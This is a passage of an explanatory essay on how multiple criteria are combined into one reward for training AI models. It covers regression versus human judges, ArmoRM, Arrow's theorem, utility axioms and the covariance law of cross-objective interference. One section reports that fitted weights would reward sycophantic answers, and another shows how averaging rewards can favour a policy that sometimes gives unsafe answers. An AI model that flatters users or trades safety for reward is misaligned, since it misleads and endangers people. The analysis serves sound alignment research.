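| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The "model of the judge" is a regression that estimates the judge's implicit weights and applies them to every case. It beat the judge in all five studies. The random weights were random only in size, since the researchers made each factor count in the right direction. Equal weights beat the average judge every time, although 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists who made diagnoses did better than equal weights. In three of four studies, equal weights also beat weights fitted to the outcome itself. Not all the judges were experts, since graduate students made the predictions about grades.

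Formulas outperform human judges partly because they are consistent. A person may judge the same evidence differently after a hard case or a long day, while a formula always gives the same result. A formula that models a judge keeps that judge's average priorities without this variation.

Another reason is that different weights often produce similar rankings. Take two criteria, X and Y, with the same spread and a correlation of r. One rater counts Y twice as much as X, and another does the opposite. The correlation between their totals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, is:

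(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If the criteria are unrelated, this comes to 0.80, a figure Dawes also gives. With r = 0.5 it rises to 0.93, so the two raters would rank answers almost identically. But it falls to 0.50 with r = −0.5, and to zero with r = −0.8. The choice of weights therefore matters little when good answers tend to be good on every criterion, but a lot when the criteria conflict.

Fitted weights also contain sampling error, which can outweigh their advantage over equal weights. Dawes estimates that they can need up to 15 or 20 observations per criterion before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The regressions in the short-story study had 12 observations per criterion.

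Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and scoring the relevant factors but bad at combining them. The clearest example is a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors scored features of patients' biopsies and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' feature scores did predict survival.

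### When there is no outcome to predict

All these comparisons depend on an outcome that shows whether the person or the formula was right. Some judgments of AI answers have one, such as whether a program runs or a factual claim is true. But no later event shows whether the cautious rhyme was better than the direct one. If the aim is to give people what they prefer, their preference is the standard, so a formula can remove inconsistency from a rater's verdicts but can't show that the rater's priorities are wrong.

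Dawes recommends formulas even without a measurable outcome, as long as people know which factors matter and in which direction. In his main example, from Denver in 1974, politicians and campaigners were arguing over which bullets the police should use, mixing questions of ballistics with questions of policy. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts score each bullet on those effects, which were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power and was less likely to cause injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

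This is good evidence for having one group of people score the criteria and another set the weights. It is weaker evidence for equal weights, because a bullet that improves on the old one on every criterion beats it under any positive weights. Equal weights also weren't neutral, because the experts' scores for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so what was practically one criterion got two thirds of the total weight. Whoever divides a rubric into items can likewise change its priorities without changing the weights.

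### Where a formula's weights come from

A developer can set the weights by hand. This makes them visible and easy to change, and someone is responsible for them, but the developer may have little basis for choosing a weight of 0.3 over 0.4.

A common alternative is to fit the weights to people's overall preferences, using the regression described above. This restores the raters' implicit weights, including any that the developer would have rejected. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Marcus Williams (2024) fitted weights for 12 criteria, and only the weight for avoiding sycophancy came out negative. Williams takes this to mean that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A policy trained with these weights would be rewarded for sycophancy. Because the criteria were separate, Williams could see the problem and suggest making that weight zero or positive,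 although this would predict the human choices slightly less well.

Fitted weights also depend on whose preferences they are fitted to. Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. When they refitted the weights to each dataset without changing the judges' verdicts on each criterion, average agreement with the dataset's labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A few hundred labelled pairs per dataset gave much of the gain. Imitating a particular group's priorities therefore takes few labels, but someone still has to choose which group to imitate.

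A formula can also change its weights with the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts scores on 19 criteria. A small gating network takes the model's representation of the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, after a correction for length. Safety can then count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. In the earlier example, answer A was correct but unclear and answer B was middling. If the gate gave correctness a weight of 0.7 for a legal question and 0.3 for a child's question, A would get the higher reward for the legal question and B for the child's.

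ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer. The conventional reward model it was built from, which is the same size, scored 83.6. ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings, so the gate may explain only part of the gain.

The researchers trained the gate on ten datasets of overall preferences instead of setting its weights by hand, so it learns the raters' implicit weights separately for each kind of prompt. These weights are harder to inspect than a fixed list. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for analysing reward models, points out that any single set of weights would misrepresent ArmoRM because the effective weighting differs from prompt to prompt.

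### Tests of separate and overall feedback

An overall verdict gives little information about any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) formalises this by splitting the quality gap behind an overall comparison into two parts:

overall gap = α × (gap on one criterion) + (contribution of all the others)

Here α is the criterion's share of the judge's attention. Suppose an answer leads by 2 points on correctness, α for correctness is 0.2, and the other criteria cancel out. In the logistic model with a scale of one, a judge asked only about correctness picks this answer 88% of the time, while a judge asked for an overall verdict picks it 60% of the time. If the other criteria count against the answer by more than 0.4 points after weighting, the overall verdict usually goes the other way, and nobody can tell why from the label alone. The calculation assumes that judges are equally noisy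 on both questions.

Williams tested whether training on separate feedback also produces better models. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers on each of the 12 criteria, and Williams trained one preference model per criterion. Williams combined the models' scores using seven rules, including a weighted sum, the median, the lowest score and a product. Every rule tested for accuracy predicted human preferences better than a single model trained on general comparisons. Across more than 4,000 comparisons, crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the separate criteria by a large margin.

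The combining rules differed by no more than noise. This could be because the criteria mostly rose and fell together, as some did, so the rules may differ more where the criteria conflict. The advantage of using separate criteria also shrank as the models grew. The largest had 7 billion parameters, so the advantage may be much smaller for current systems.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić et al., 2026) found that separate scoring can do worse than a single overall verdict. It tested how well a language model predicts which of two coding answers people prefer, on 3,785 pairs that included web pages and games. A single overall verdict matched the human choice 60.4% of the time. Five versions of existing rubric methods, which score each answer on its own and compare the totals, matched it 48.1% to 55.0% of the time. Comparing the two answers directly on each criterion raised the best of these to 61.8%,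 though the switch also changed how the method combined its verdicts.

Their full system reached 66.3%. It compares the answers on each criterion, discards verdicts that change when the answers swap places, and passes the rest to a final judge that also sees both answers. Li and colleagues preferred a judge to a weighted sum because one serious bug can outweigh several small advantages in style. Part of the gain came from written guidance about what people tend to value, which the researchers derived from other human choices. With the same guidance, a single overall verdict reached 64.4%, so the criteria added about 2 percentage points. The best method here was therefore an overall judgment informed by the separate verdicts. Since the target was people's overall preference, the test can't show whether those people weighed the criteria well.

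### The case for overall judgment

The strongest reason to let a rater weigh the criteria is that the rater can notice something the formula leaves out. In an example of Meehl's, retold in the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, and a clinician who knows that the person has just broken a leg can safely overrule it. A user might also ask for a dessert recipe and mention that a guest has a nut allergy. Under a general rubric for recipes, a clear, accurate recipe for almond cake could get full marks, but an attentive rater would reject it. A rubric written for that prompt could cover the allergy if its author noticed it.

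A rater can also account for interactions between criteria. Clear writing makes a correct answer more useful, but it can make a wrong answer more misleading. A weighted sum gives clarity the same credit in both cases. ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can't give clarity less weight when the answer is wrong.

Cao and colleagues found some evidence that fixed weights miss part of what people and other labellers prefer. With all the training data, fine-tuning a judge on overall labels beat a weighted sum of its verdicts on 87 criteria by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points for three of the four judges, but did worse than the sum for the fourth. Interactions between criteria could explain the gains, but fine-tuning may also have improved how the judges read the answers.

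Meehl warned that clinicians rarely have information as decisive as a broken leg, and people can easily overrule a formula too often. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no known clinician did better overall. People notice a formula's absurd mistakes more easily than a rater's inconsistency, which shows up only when someone compares many of the rater's judgments.

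As a safeguard, the developer can ask raters to name the fact that made them depart from the formula. Another rater can check a fact such as an allergy or a serious bug, and if the same reason keeps coming up, the developer can add it to the rubric. A rater who can't give a reason may still be right, especially on matters of taste, but nobody can tell that judgment apart from a halo effect.

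## What must be true for one number to represent several values

Training usually uses one number for each answer, whether a rater or a formula weighs the criteria. Adding up scores to get that number requires assumptions about the ratings, and maximizing it also requires assumptions about the preferences behind them. Economists and mathematicians worked out most of these assumptions between the 1940s and the 1970s.

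### Ratings as ordered labels

A rater who scores an answer 4 for correctness has picked the highest of five ordered labels. The step from 2 to 3 may not be worth as much as the step from 3 to 4, but adding scores treats all steps as equal.

In the earlier example, answer A has 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity, while answer B has 2 for each, so A wins by 5 to 4 with equal weights. Suppose the developer relabels the correctness scale from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 2.25, 2.5, perhaps because errors matter less once an answer gets the main point right. The answers still rank the same on correctness, but A's total falls to 3.5 while B's stays at 4, so B wins. If the ratings only show how answers rank, both sets of labels describe the answers equally well, and the winner depends on which set the developer happened to use.

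Averaging several raters' scores relies on the same assumption. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 have a higher mean than ratings of 1, 2 and 2, but a lower mean after the relabelling. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) therefore objects to schemes that assign arbitrary points to grades, such as 10 for "Excellent", 7 for "Very Good" and 5 for "Good".

Other ways of combining scores need different things from the ratings:

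| Rule | What the ratings must provide | A change that can reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Equal steps within each criterion, and a rate of exchange between criteria | Uneven relabelling of one criterion |
| Product | A true zero on each criterion | Scoring from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 |
| Lowest score | Labels that mean the same on every criterion | Relabelling one criterion but not the others |
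| Strict priority | Only the order within each criterion | None |

Under the product rule, A and B tie at 4, but if the same labels ran from 1 to 5, A would win 10 to 9. Strict priority ranks answers by one criterion and uses the others only to break ties.

Relabelling the scores on each criterion without changing their order can't give a higher total to an answer that is worse on every criterion, so it can change which answer ranks higher only when criteria conflict. Some criteria have a natural unit, such as the number of words or the share of tests that a program passes, but equal changes in the quantity need not be equally valuable. For example, cutting 100 words usually matters more in a 200-word answer than in a 2,000-word one.

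### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

A developer could try to avoid these assumptions by using only the order of the answers on each criterion and counting wins. Suppose three answers, P, Q and R, rank as follows, from best to worst:

- Correctness: P, Q, R
- Clarity: Q, R, P
- Brevity: R, P, Q

P beats Q on two of the three criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. No reward function can reproduce these majority verdicts, because it would have to score P above Q, Q above R, and R above P.

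In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands. Arrow's theorem was about voters, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, puts criteria in their place to study how scientists choose between theories. Arrow himself had already applied the theorem to industrial decisions with Hervé Raynaud in 1986, as Morreau notes. Applied to answers, the theorem concerns any rule that takes a ranking on each criterion and returns one overall ranking. It lists four conditions:

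- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one answer beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two answers depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No criterion is a "dictator", whose verdict always decides the overall order when it favours one answer over another.

With three or more answers, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Dropping the ban on dictators allows one value to have strict priority over the others. Okasha considers giving fit to the data this priority in science, but objects that data contain noise, so a slightly better fit may mean nothing. The objection applies equally to human ratings. Raters score coherence unreliably, yet if it had strict priority, a one-point difference in coherence would override any advantage in correctness.

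Some training methods violate the condition about pairs. GDPO divides each criterion's scores by their spread within the group of sampled answers, so a third answer can change the order of A and B. With equal weights, adding an answer that scores 2 for correctness and 0 for clarity puts A ahead, but adding one that scores 0 for correctness and 2 for clarity puts B ahead.

The economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to mean that rankings contain too little information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Okasha applies Sen's remedy, which is to give the rule numbers instead of rankings. Equal steps within each criterion aren't enough, because the rule also needs a rate of exchange between criteria, which weights are supposed to express. If A leads B by 2 points on correctness and trails by 1 on clarity, A wins when the points are added. But if we can't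 say how a point of clarity compares with a point of correctness, we could just as well count clarity in units one third the size. A would then trail by 3 on clarity and lose overall. Okasha finds it hard to see what could justify a rate of exchange between simplicity and accuracy in science, though percentage gains are comparable when both criteria have a true zero.

Boyer-Kassem's alternative makes weaker assumptions. Raters use one set of grades for all criteria, and "Good" has to mean the same on each. Infinitely many rules then satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. Adding a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades leaves only one rule, which compares median grades and has a procedure for ties. In one example, an astronomer around 1600 grades two theories on accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Ptolemy's gets Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's gets Good, Bad and Very Good.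 Both medians are Good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. The median rule doesn't assume equal steps between grades, but someone still has to set the weights.

### Preferences that one number can represent

Another approach is to start from preferences between whole outcomes, without scoring any criteria. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when numbers can represent such preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use this theorem to work out when Sutton's hypothesis holds, that is, when pursuing a goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward.

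The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A policy is a gamble in this sense, because it gives each possible answer a probability. If X, Y and Z are any gambles, the preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
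- Independence: if the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to the same coin flip between Y and Z, however the coin is weighted. (Arrow's condition about pairs often goes by a similar name but is a different requirement.)
- Continuity: if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These axioms hold if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

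Continuity lets us find the numbers. We can give the best possible answer a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a developer is indifferent between getting answer B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best answer and a 30% chance of the worst, B's utility is 0.7. Independence ensures that averaging these utilities, weighted by probability, ranks more complicated gambles correctly. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a difference of 0.1 means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which may not be true of a one-point difference in ratings.

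Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The axioms apply to the designer's preferences between whole trips, not to these separate criteria. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, one number represents them, however many values influenced them.

Reinforcement learning often adds up rewards that arrive one step at a time, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let X and Y be two possible continuations of a task, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. The axiom requires that

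u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it. Utility then splits into a reward for the step and a discounted value for the rest:

u(t, then X) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(X)

Suppose an AI agent writes a two-part report that should use the same units throughout. Metric units are better in the second part if the first part used them, and worse if it didn't, so a reward that depends only on the latest step can't represent this goal. A reward that also depends on a record of earlier steps can. Standard RLHF does something similar, because the reward model scores the whole prompt and answer together. The fifth axiom matters more for agents that receive rewards during long tasks.

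### Strict priority and continuity

Suppose a developer gives safety strict priority over clarity. The best outcome is a safe, clear answer, the next best is a safe but unclear one, and the worst is an unsafe one. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be as good as the safe but unclear answer. But any chance of an unsafe answer, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse, and removing that chance makes it better because a safe, clear answer is then certain. No probability makes the two options equally good, so no utility function represents these preferences.

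A large weight on safety can give it strict priority over clarity when single answers are compared, but not when average rewards are compared. With scores from 0 to 4, the formula 5 × safety + clarity ranks single answers correctly, because a one-point lead in safety outweighs the largest possible lead in clarity. But a policy that always scores 4 for safety and 1 for clarity has an average reward of 21, while a policy that always scores 4 for clarity, but scores 4 for safety only 90% of the time and 0 otherwise, has an average of 22. Training would therefore favour the policy that sometimes gives unsafe answers. Raising the weight on safety to 1,000 lowers the rate of unsafe answers at which this happens, but the second policy would still earn the higher average if one in 2,000 of its answers were unsafe.

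The demand to put safety first may not be a serious objection to using one number. A developer who refused to accept any probability of harm could hardly release a system that answers questions, so most people who say "safety first" probably mean giving safety a very large weight. Others mean a limit on how often harm occurs, and Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can also violate continuity and independence.

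### Incomparable values and completeness

Completeness fails if one outcome is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this can happen when each option is better in some respects. Her example in *The possibility of parity* (2002) is a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make the accounting career better. But it may well not, and then the careers weren't equal to begin with. Chang says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

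Suppose raters split evenly between a frank answer and a comforting answer to a bereaved person's question, and 99% prefer the frank answer with a typo corrected to the original frank answer. A reward model based on log odds would give the original frank answer and the comforting answer equal rewards, and the corrected answer 4.6 points more. It would therefore predict that 99% prefer the corrected answer to the comforting one. If raters still split about evenly between those two, no set of rewards fits all three results.

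Chang counts being on a par as a way of comparing, so such options are still comparable on this view. But the theorem's completeness condition requires one option to be better than, worse than or equal to the other, so parity violates it too. Wlodek Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that if none of these three relations holds, numbers can't represent even the order of the options.

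The careers case has other explanations. One career may be better without our knowing it, or "better" may be vague. Chang also argues for comparability with a chain of small changes. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. If we improve the sculptor a little at a time until he matches Michelangelo, no single small improvement should make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo should be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so removing any number of grains doesn't either.

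Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) give one of the strongest defences of completeness in *The case for comparability*. They argue from the logic of words like "better" and "taller" that if two things can be assessed on some scale, one must be at least as high on it as the other. For example, if one answer is good and another is not, it seems to follow that the first is better. But without comparability, we can conclude only that the second is not at least as good as the first, which leaves open that neither is better. Semanticists widely assume comparability, although many philosophers reject it, as Dorr and colleagues acknowledge in a companion paper.

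Their argument requires "good" to have the same meaning throughout. A rater asked which answer is better, without being told for whom or for what purpose, may switch between meanings. More specific instructions could then remove some apparent incomparability. But even if one answer must be at least as good as the other, raters may not know which, and their preferences may still be incomplete.

The practical argument for completeness is that the system has to give some reply. Boyer-Kassem makes a similar point about scientists, who have to choose which theory to work on but can divide research funding between rivals. But having to choose an option doesn't make it better than the others. If the frank and comforting answers are on a par, any difference in their rewards trains the policy to favor one of them without support from anyone's values.

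### From a utility function to a weighted sum

Even preferences that satisfy all the axioms may not fit a weighted sum. Criteria can interact, as clarity and correctness did in an earlier example. Suppose a developer judges answers on correctness and confidence of tone, with these utilities:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | 0 | 4 |

These four scores, one for each combination of correctness and confidence, are a valid utility function. But adding a score for correctness to a score for confidence can't reproduce them, because confidence adds 4 points to a correct answer and takes 4 from a wrong one. If correct and wrong answers were equally common, a regression would give confidence a weight of zero, even though it changes the score in every case.

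The general condition for a sum is mutual preferential independence, which the economist Gérard Debreu used in a theorem published in 1960. It requires that preferences over any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the remaining ones. For example, how much brevity someone would give up for a gain in clarity must not depend on how correct the answer is. With at least three criteria that matter, and some assumptions about continuity, this condition guarantees that a sum can represent the order of the outcomes:

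value = v₁(score₁) + v₂(score₂) + … + vₖ(scoreₖ)

Each v can be a curve. A weighted sum of the raw scores also requires every v to be a straight line, which is the assumption of equal steps again. On the relabelled correctness scale, a sum exists, but it can't use the raw scores because the last steps count for less.

Training needs a stronger condition than Debreu's because it maximizes an average over many answers. Multiplying two scores ranks single answers exactly as adding their logarithms does, as long as no score is zero, but the two methods can rank policies differently. For example, one policy might always score 2 on both criteria, while another scores 4 on both half the time and 1 on both the other half. The average product is 4 for the first policy and 8.5 for the second, while the average sum of logarithms is the same for both.

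In their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the condition under which a sum can also represent preferences between gambles. Those preferences must depend only on how likely each level of each criterion is, and not on which levels occur together. Suppose we offer the developer two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives either a correct, confident answer or a wrong, hedged one. The second gives either a correct, hedged answer or a wrong, confident one. Each criterion has the same probabilities in both gambles, so a sum can represent the developer's preferences only if the developer is indifferent between them. With the utilities in the table, the expected utilities are 7 and 3, so the developer prefers the first gamble and a sum doesn't work.

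Redefining the criteria sometimes solves the problem. If the developer replaces confidence with calibration, which is good when correct answers are confident and wrong ones are hedged, then 6 points for correctness plus 4 for calibration reproduces all four utilities. This simplifies the formula but makes judging harder, because the judge now has to know whether the answer is correct before scoring its tone.

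### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. They hold that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method for maximizing one reward to separate methods for special cases, such as problems with several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues dispute both claims.

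Their first objection is that utility may not be linear. A weighted sum can miss some good compromises, depending on the shape of the Pareto front, and no single number can represent strict priority among values. The point about compromises counts more against weighted sums than against single numbers, because a non-linear rule, such as taking an answer's lowest score, also gives one number that a policy can maximize.

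A single number per answer fails when the developer cares about averages across answers. Suppose a policy alternates between answers that score 4 and 0 on two criteria and answers that score 0 and 4. If the reward is an answer's lowest score, every answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0. But the policy averages 2 on each criterion, so the lowest of its averages is 2. If each user sees only one answer, the reward of 0 better describes what they get. The averages may matter more to a firm that wants its system to be adequate on each criterion over a month. In general, no reward for individual answers can represent the lowest of those averages.

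Vamplew and colleagues also argue that goals change. An agent that receives separate rewards can act on its current priorities while learning what would be best under others, which is hard to do with only a total. With equal weights, a total of 5 could come from scores of 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, so nobody can work out the total under new weights without the separate scores. This objection would hold even if a perfect utility function existed at every moment, because it concerns what the agent can learn from its experience. It matters little if the priorities are unlikely to change.

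On generality, they reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for several rewards also cover the scalar case. They accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop its own internal goals, as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with hunger, thirst and social attachment. But they think it is more practical to build in several objectives than to hope an agent will discover them.

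Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take a more moderate position. They credit the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success but point out that anyone who writes down a reward function assumes the goal satisfies all five axioms. Besides incomparable values, they mention the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the independence axiom rules out this pair of preferences.

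Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of this kind by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour, which can be irrational even when the goals are not. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it is less helpful to a developer, who has to infer the goals from the behaviour.

### Finding the right number

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable number exists, but the developer still has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that we could describe all of a squirrel's behaviour as maximizing a reward called "survival", but this wouldn't tell us how to build a reward that makes a machine behave like a squirrel.

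Bowling and colleagues provide a procedure for constructing a reward from preferences. It sorts all the possible steps from worst to best, then finds break-even gambles to measure the distances between them. This is practical when there are few possible steps, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 fragments each. Developers therefore have to collect judgments on a tiny sample of answers and train a reward model to generalize from them.

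The judgments also come from many people. If three raters rank answers P, Q and R the way the three criteria did earlier, each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent the majority's preferences.

Raters also don't usually compare gambles, which the theorem requires for measuring the distance between outcomes. Standard RLHF instead infers that distance from how consistently people choose one answer over another, which is why correcting the typo in the frank answer was worth 4.6 points. If another answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and only 60% of raters notice and prefer the safe alternative, the safe answer scores only 0.4 points higher, so the typo would count more than ten times as much as the dose in training.

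## Which criteria conflict, and how training makes one fall

Training on a combined reward can lower one of its criteria even when the reward represents the developer's priorities well. Sometimes this loss is an unavoidable trade-off. If a user asks for a full account of a long contract in one sentence, the model can make its answer more complete only by making it less brief. Interference occurs when training raises some criteria and lowers another, even though the model could have avoided the loss. Someone has to settle a trade-off by choosing priorities, while a better training method might prevent interference.

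### The covariance law

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang work out when a small training step raises or lowers a criterion. They assume an idealized step that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × s) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here s is the answer's combined score, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. When η is small, this comes to approximately:

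new probability = old probability × (1 + η × (s − average s))

Answers with an above-average combined score become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The average score on a criterion m then changes by approximately:

change in m = η × Cov(score on m, s)

The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If answers with a high combined score also tend to score high on m, the covariance is positive and the step raises m. If those answers tend to score low on m, it is negative and the step lowers m even though it raises the combined score.

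For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part for each criterion:

Cov(score on m, s) = w₁ × Cov(m, 1) + w₂ × Cov(m, 2) + … + wₖ × Cov(m, k)

One of these parts is m's covariance with itself, which is its variance and can't be negative. The other parts can be negative, and m falls if their sum is negative enough to outweigh the variance.

For example, suppose that a model's answers to a question vary in accuracy with a variance of 0.04 and in brevity with a variance of 0.25. The covariance between the two is −0.06, because longer answers tend to be more accurate. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the total is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.06, or −0.01, so accuracy falls. Other weights give different results:

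| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy's covariance with the total | Brevity's covariance with the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | −0.029 |

Accuracy and brevity both improve only if accuracy's weight is between 0.60 and about 0.81. Equal weights fall outside this range partly because brevity scores vary more than accuracy scores.

With two criteria, some range of weights raises both unless their scores have a correlation of exactly −1. In this example the correlation is −0.6. It would be −1 if the model gave only answers A and B from the earlier example, where A is more correct and B is clearer. The trade-off would then be real, because making A more likely would raise correctness and lower clarity whatever the weights. If the model sometimes also wrote an answer with full marks on both, some weights would raise both criteria, and a step that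 lowered one of them would be interference.

The covariances come from the model's current answers, so they change during training. Weights that help every criterion at the start may harm one later.

### Nine ways to combine the criteria

Lu and Jiang tested nine published algorithms for combining criteria. Five combine the rewards, including the plain weighted sum, and four combine the gradients, meaning the directions in which each criterion would move the model's parameters. In the main experiments, small open models solved problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and simple programs gave each answer three scores of 0 or 1:

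- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference.
- Clarity is 1 if the answer marks its result and shows steps, for instance with a numbered list or words such as "first" and "then".
- Conciseness is 1 if the answer is shorter than the average of all the answers produced so far in training.

As the answers get shorter, that average falls too, so the conciseness reward keeps pushing for still shorter answers.

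The paper defines interference as one criterion falling from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improves. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, which has 1.5 billion parameters, eight of the nine algorithms showed interference, and the ninth, PAMA, failed to learn the task. On the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum showed it. Accuracy was always the criterion that fell. The two model families also differed at larger sizes, with accuracy dropping from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. All these models are far smaller than current leading systems, where interference may be more or less common.

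Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one criterion, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. The table gives average scores at the end of training and answer lengths in tokens (word fragments).

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
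| Sum of all three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when the model trained on accuracy alone and by 0.141 when it trained on the sum, so most of the larger fall came from training on the other criteria as well.

The fall in accuracy may have been unavoidable, because the paper's definition also counts real trade-offs. The model trained on the sum is less accurate, but its answers are less than a quarter as long and slightly clearer, so neither model is better on all three criteria. Its three scores add up to 2.32, compared with 2.03 for the model trained on accuracy. This comparison is rough because conciseness in each run is scored against that run's earlier answers, but judged by the reward, training seems to have succeeded. A small model works through a problem in the text of its answer, and 113 tokens may be too few for that.

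A clearer case of avoidable loss comes from IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. The helpfulness score in this case rises with length up to 150 words. PAMA scored 0.97 on helpfulness, 0.26 on following instructions and 0.07 on conciseness. With the same model and rewards, an algorithm called MGDA scored 1.00, 0.54 and 0.96. Since MGDA did better on all three, no set of priorities could justify PAMA's result.

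### How well the law predicts a fall

The covariance law correctly predicts the decline in helpfulness on IFEval. Under the plain weighted sum, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and it ended slightly below its starting value while instruction-following improved.

On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law describes only a single small step. But many small steps that each raise accuracy can't add up to a fall, so the cause must be something the idealized step leaves out. Real steps may be too large for the approximation. They also change parameters that all prompts share, so a step that shortens the answers to one problem can harm the answers to another. The researchers also measured covariance on training problems but accuracy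 on test problems.

Another common warning sign, criteria whose gradients point in opposite directions, was also unreliable. Many algorithms for learning several things at once look for such gradients, but they were rare in these experiments, so the algorithms had little to correct.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors the covariance between each criterion's scores and the signal that training applies to the answers. When a criterion's covariance falls below a target, COVER raises that criterion's weight. It never lowers a weight. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target cut the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859 as the average answer grew from 116 to 189 tokens. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects accuracy at the expense of conciseness and doesn't improve both.

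COVER reacts to the covariance less than its design suggests. Targets within the covariance's normal range had little effect. The targets that helped were high enough that the covariance never reached them, so accuracy's weight rose at every step, from 33% of the total to 74% in the best case. A fixed schedule that gradually raised the weight might have worked as well, though the paper didn't test one on this task.

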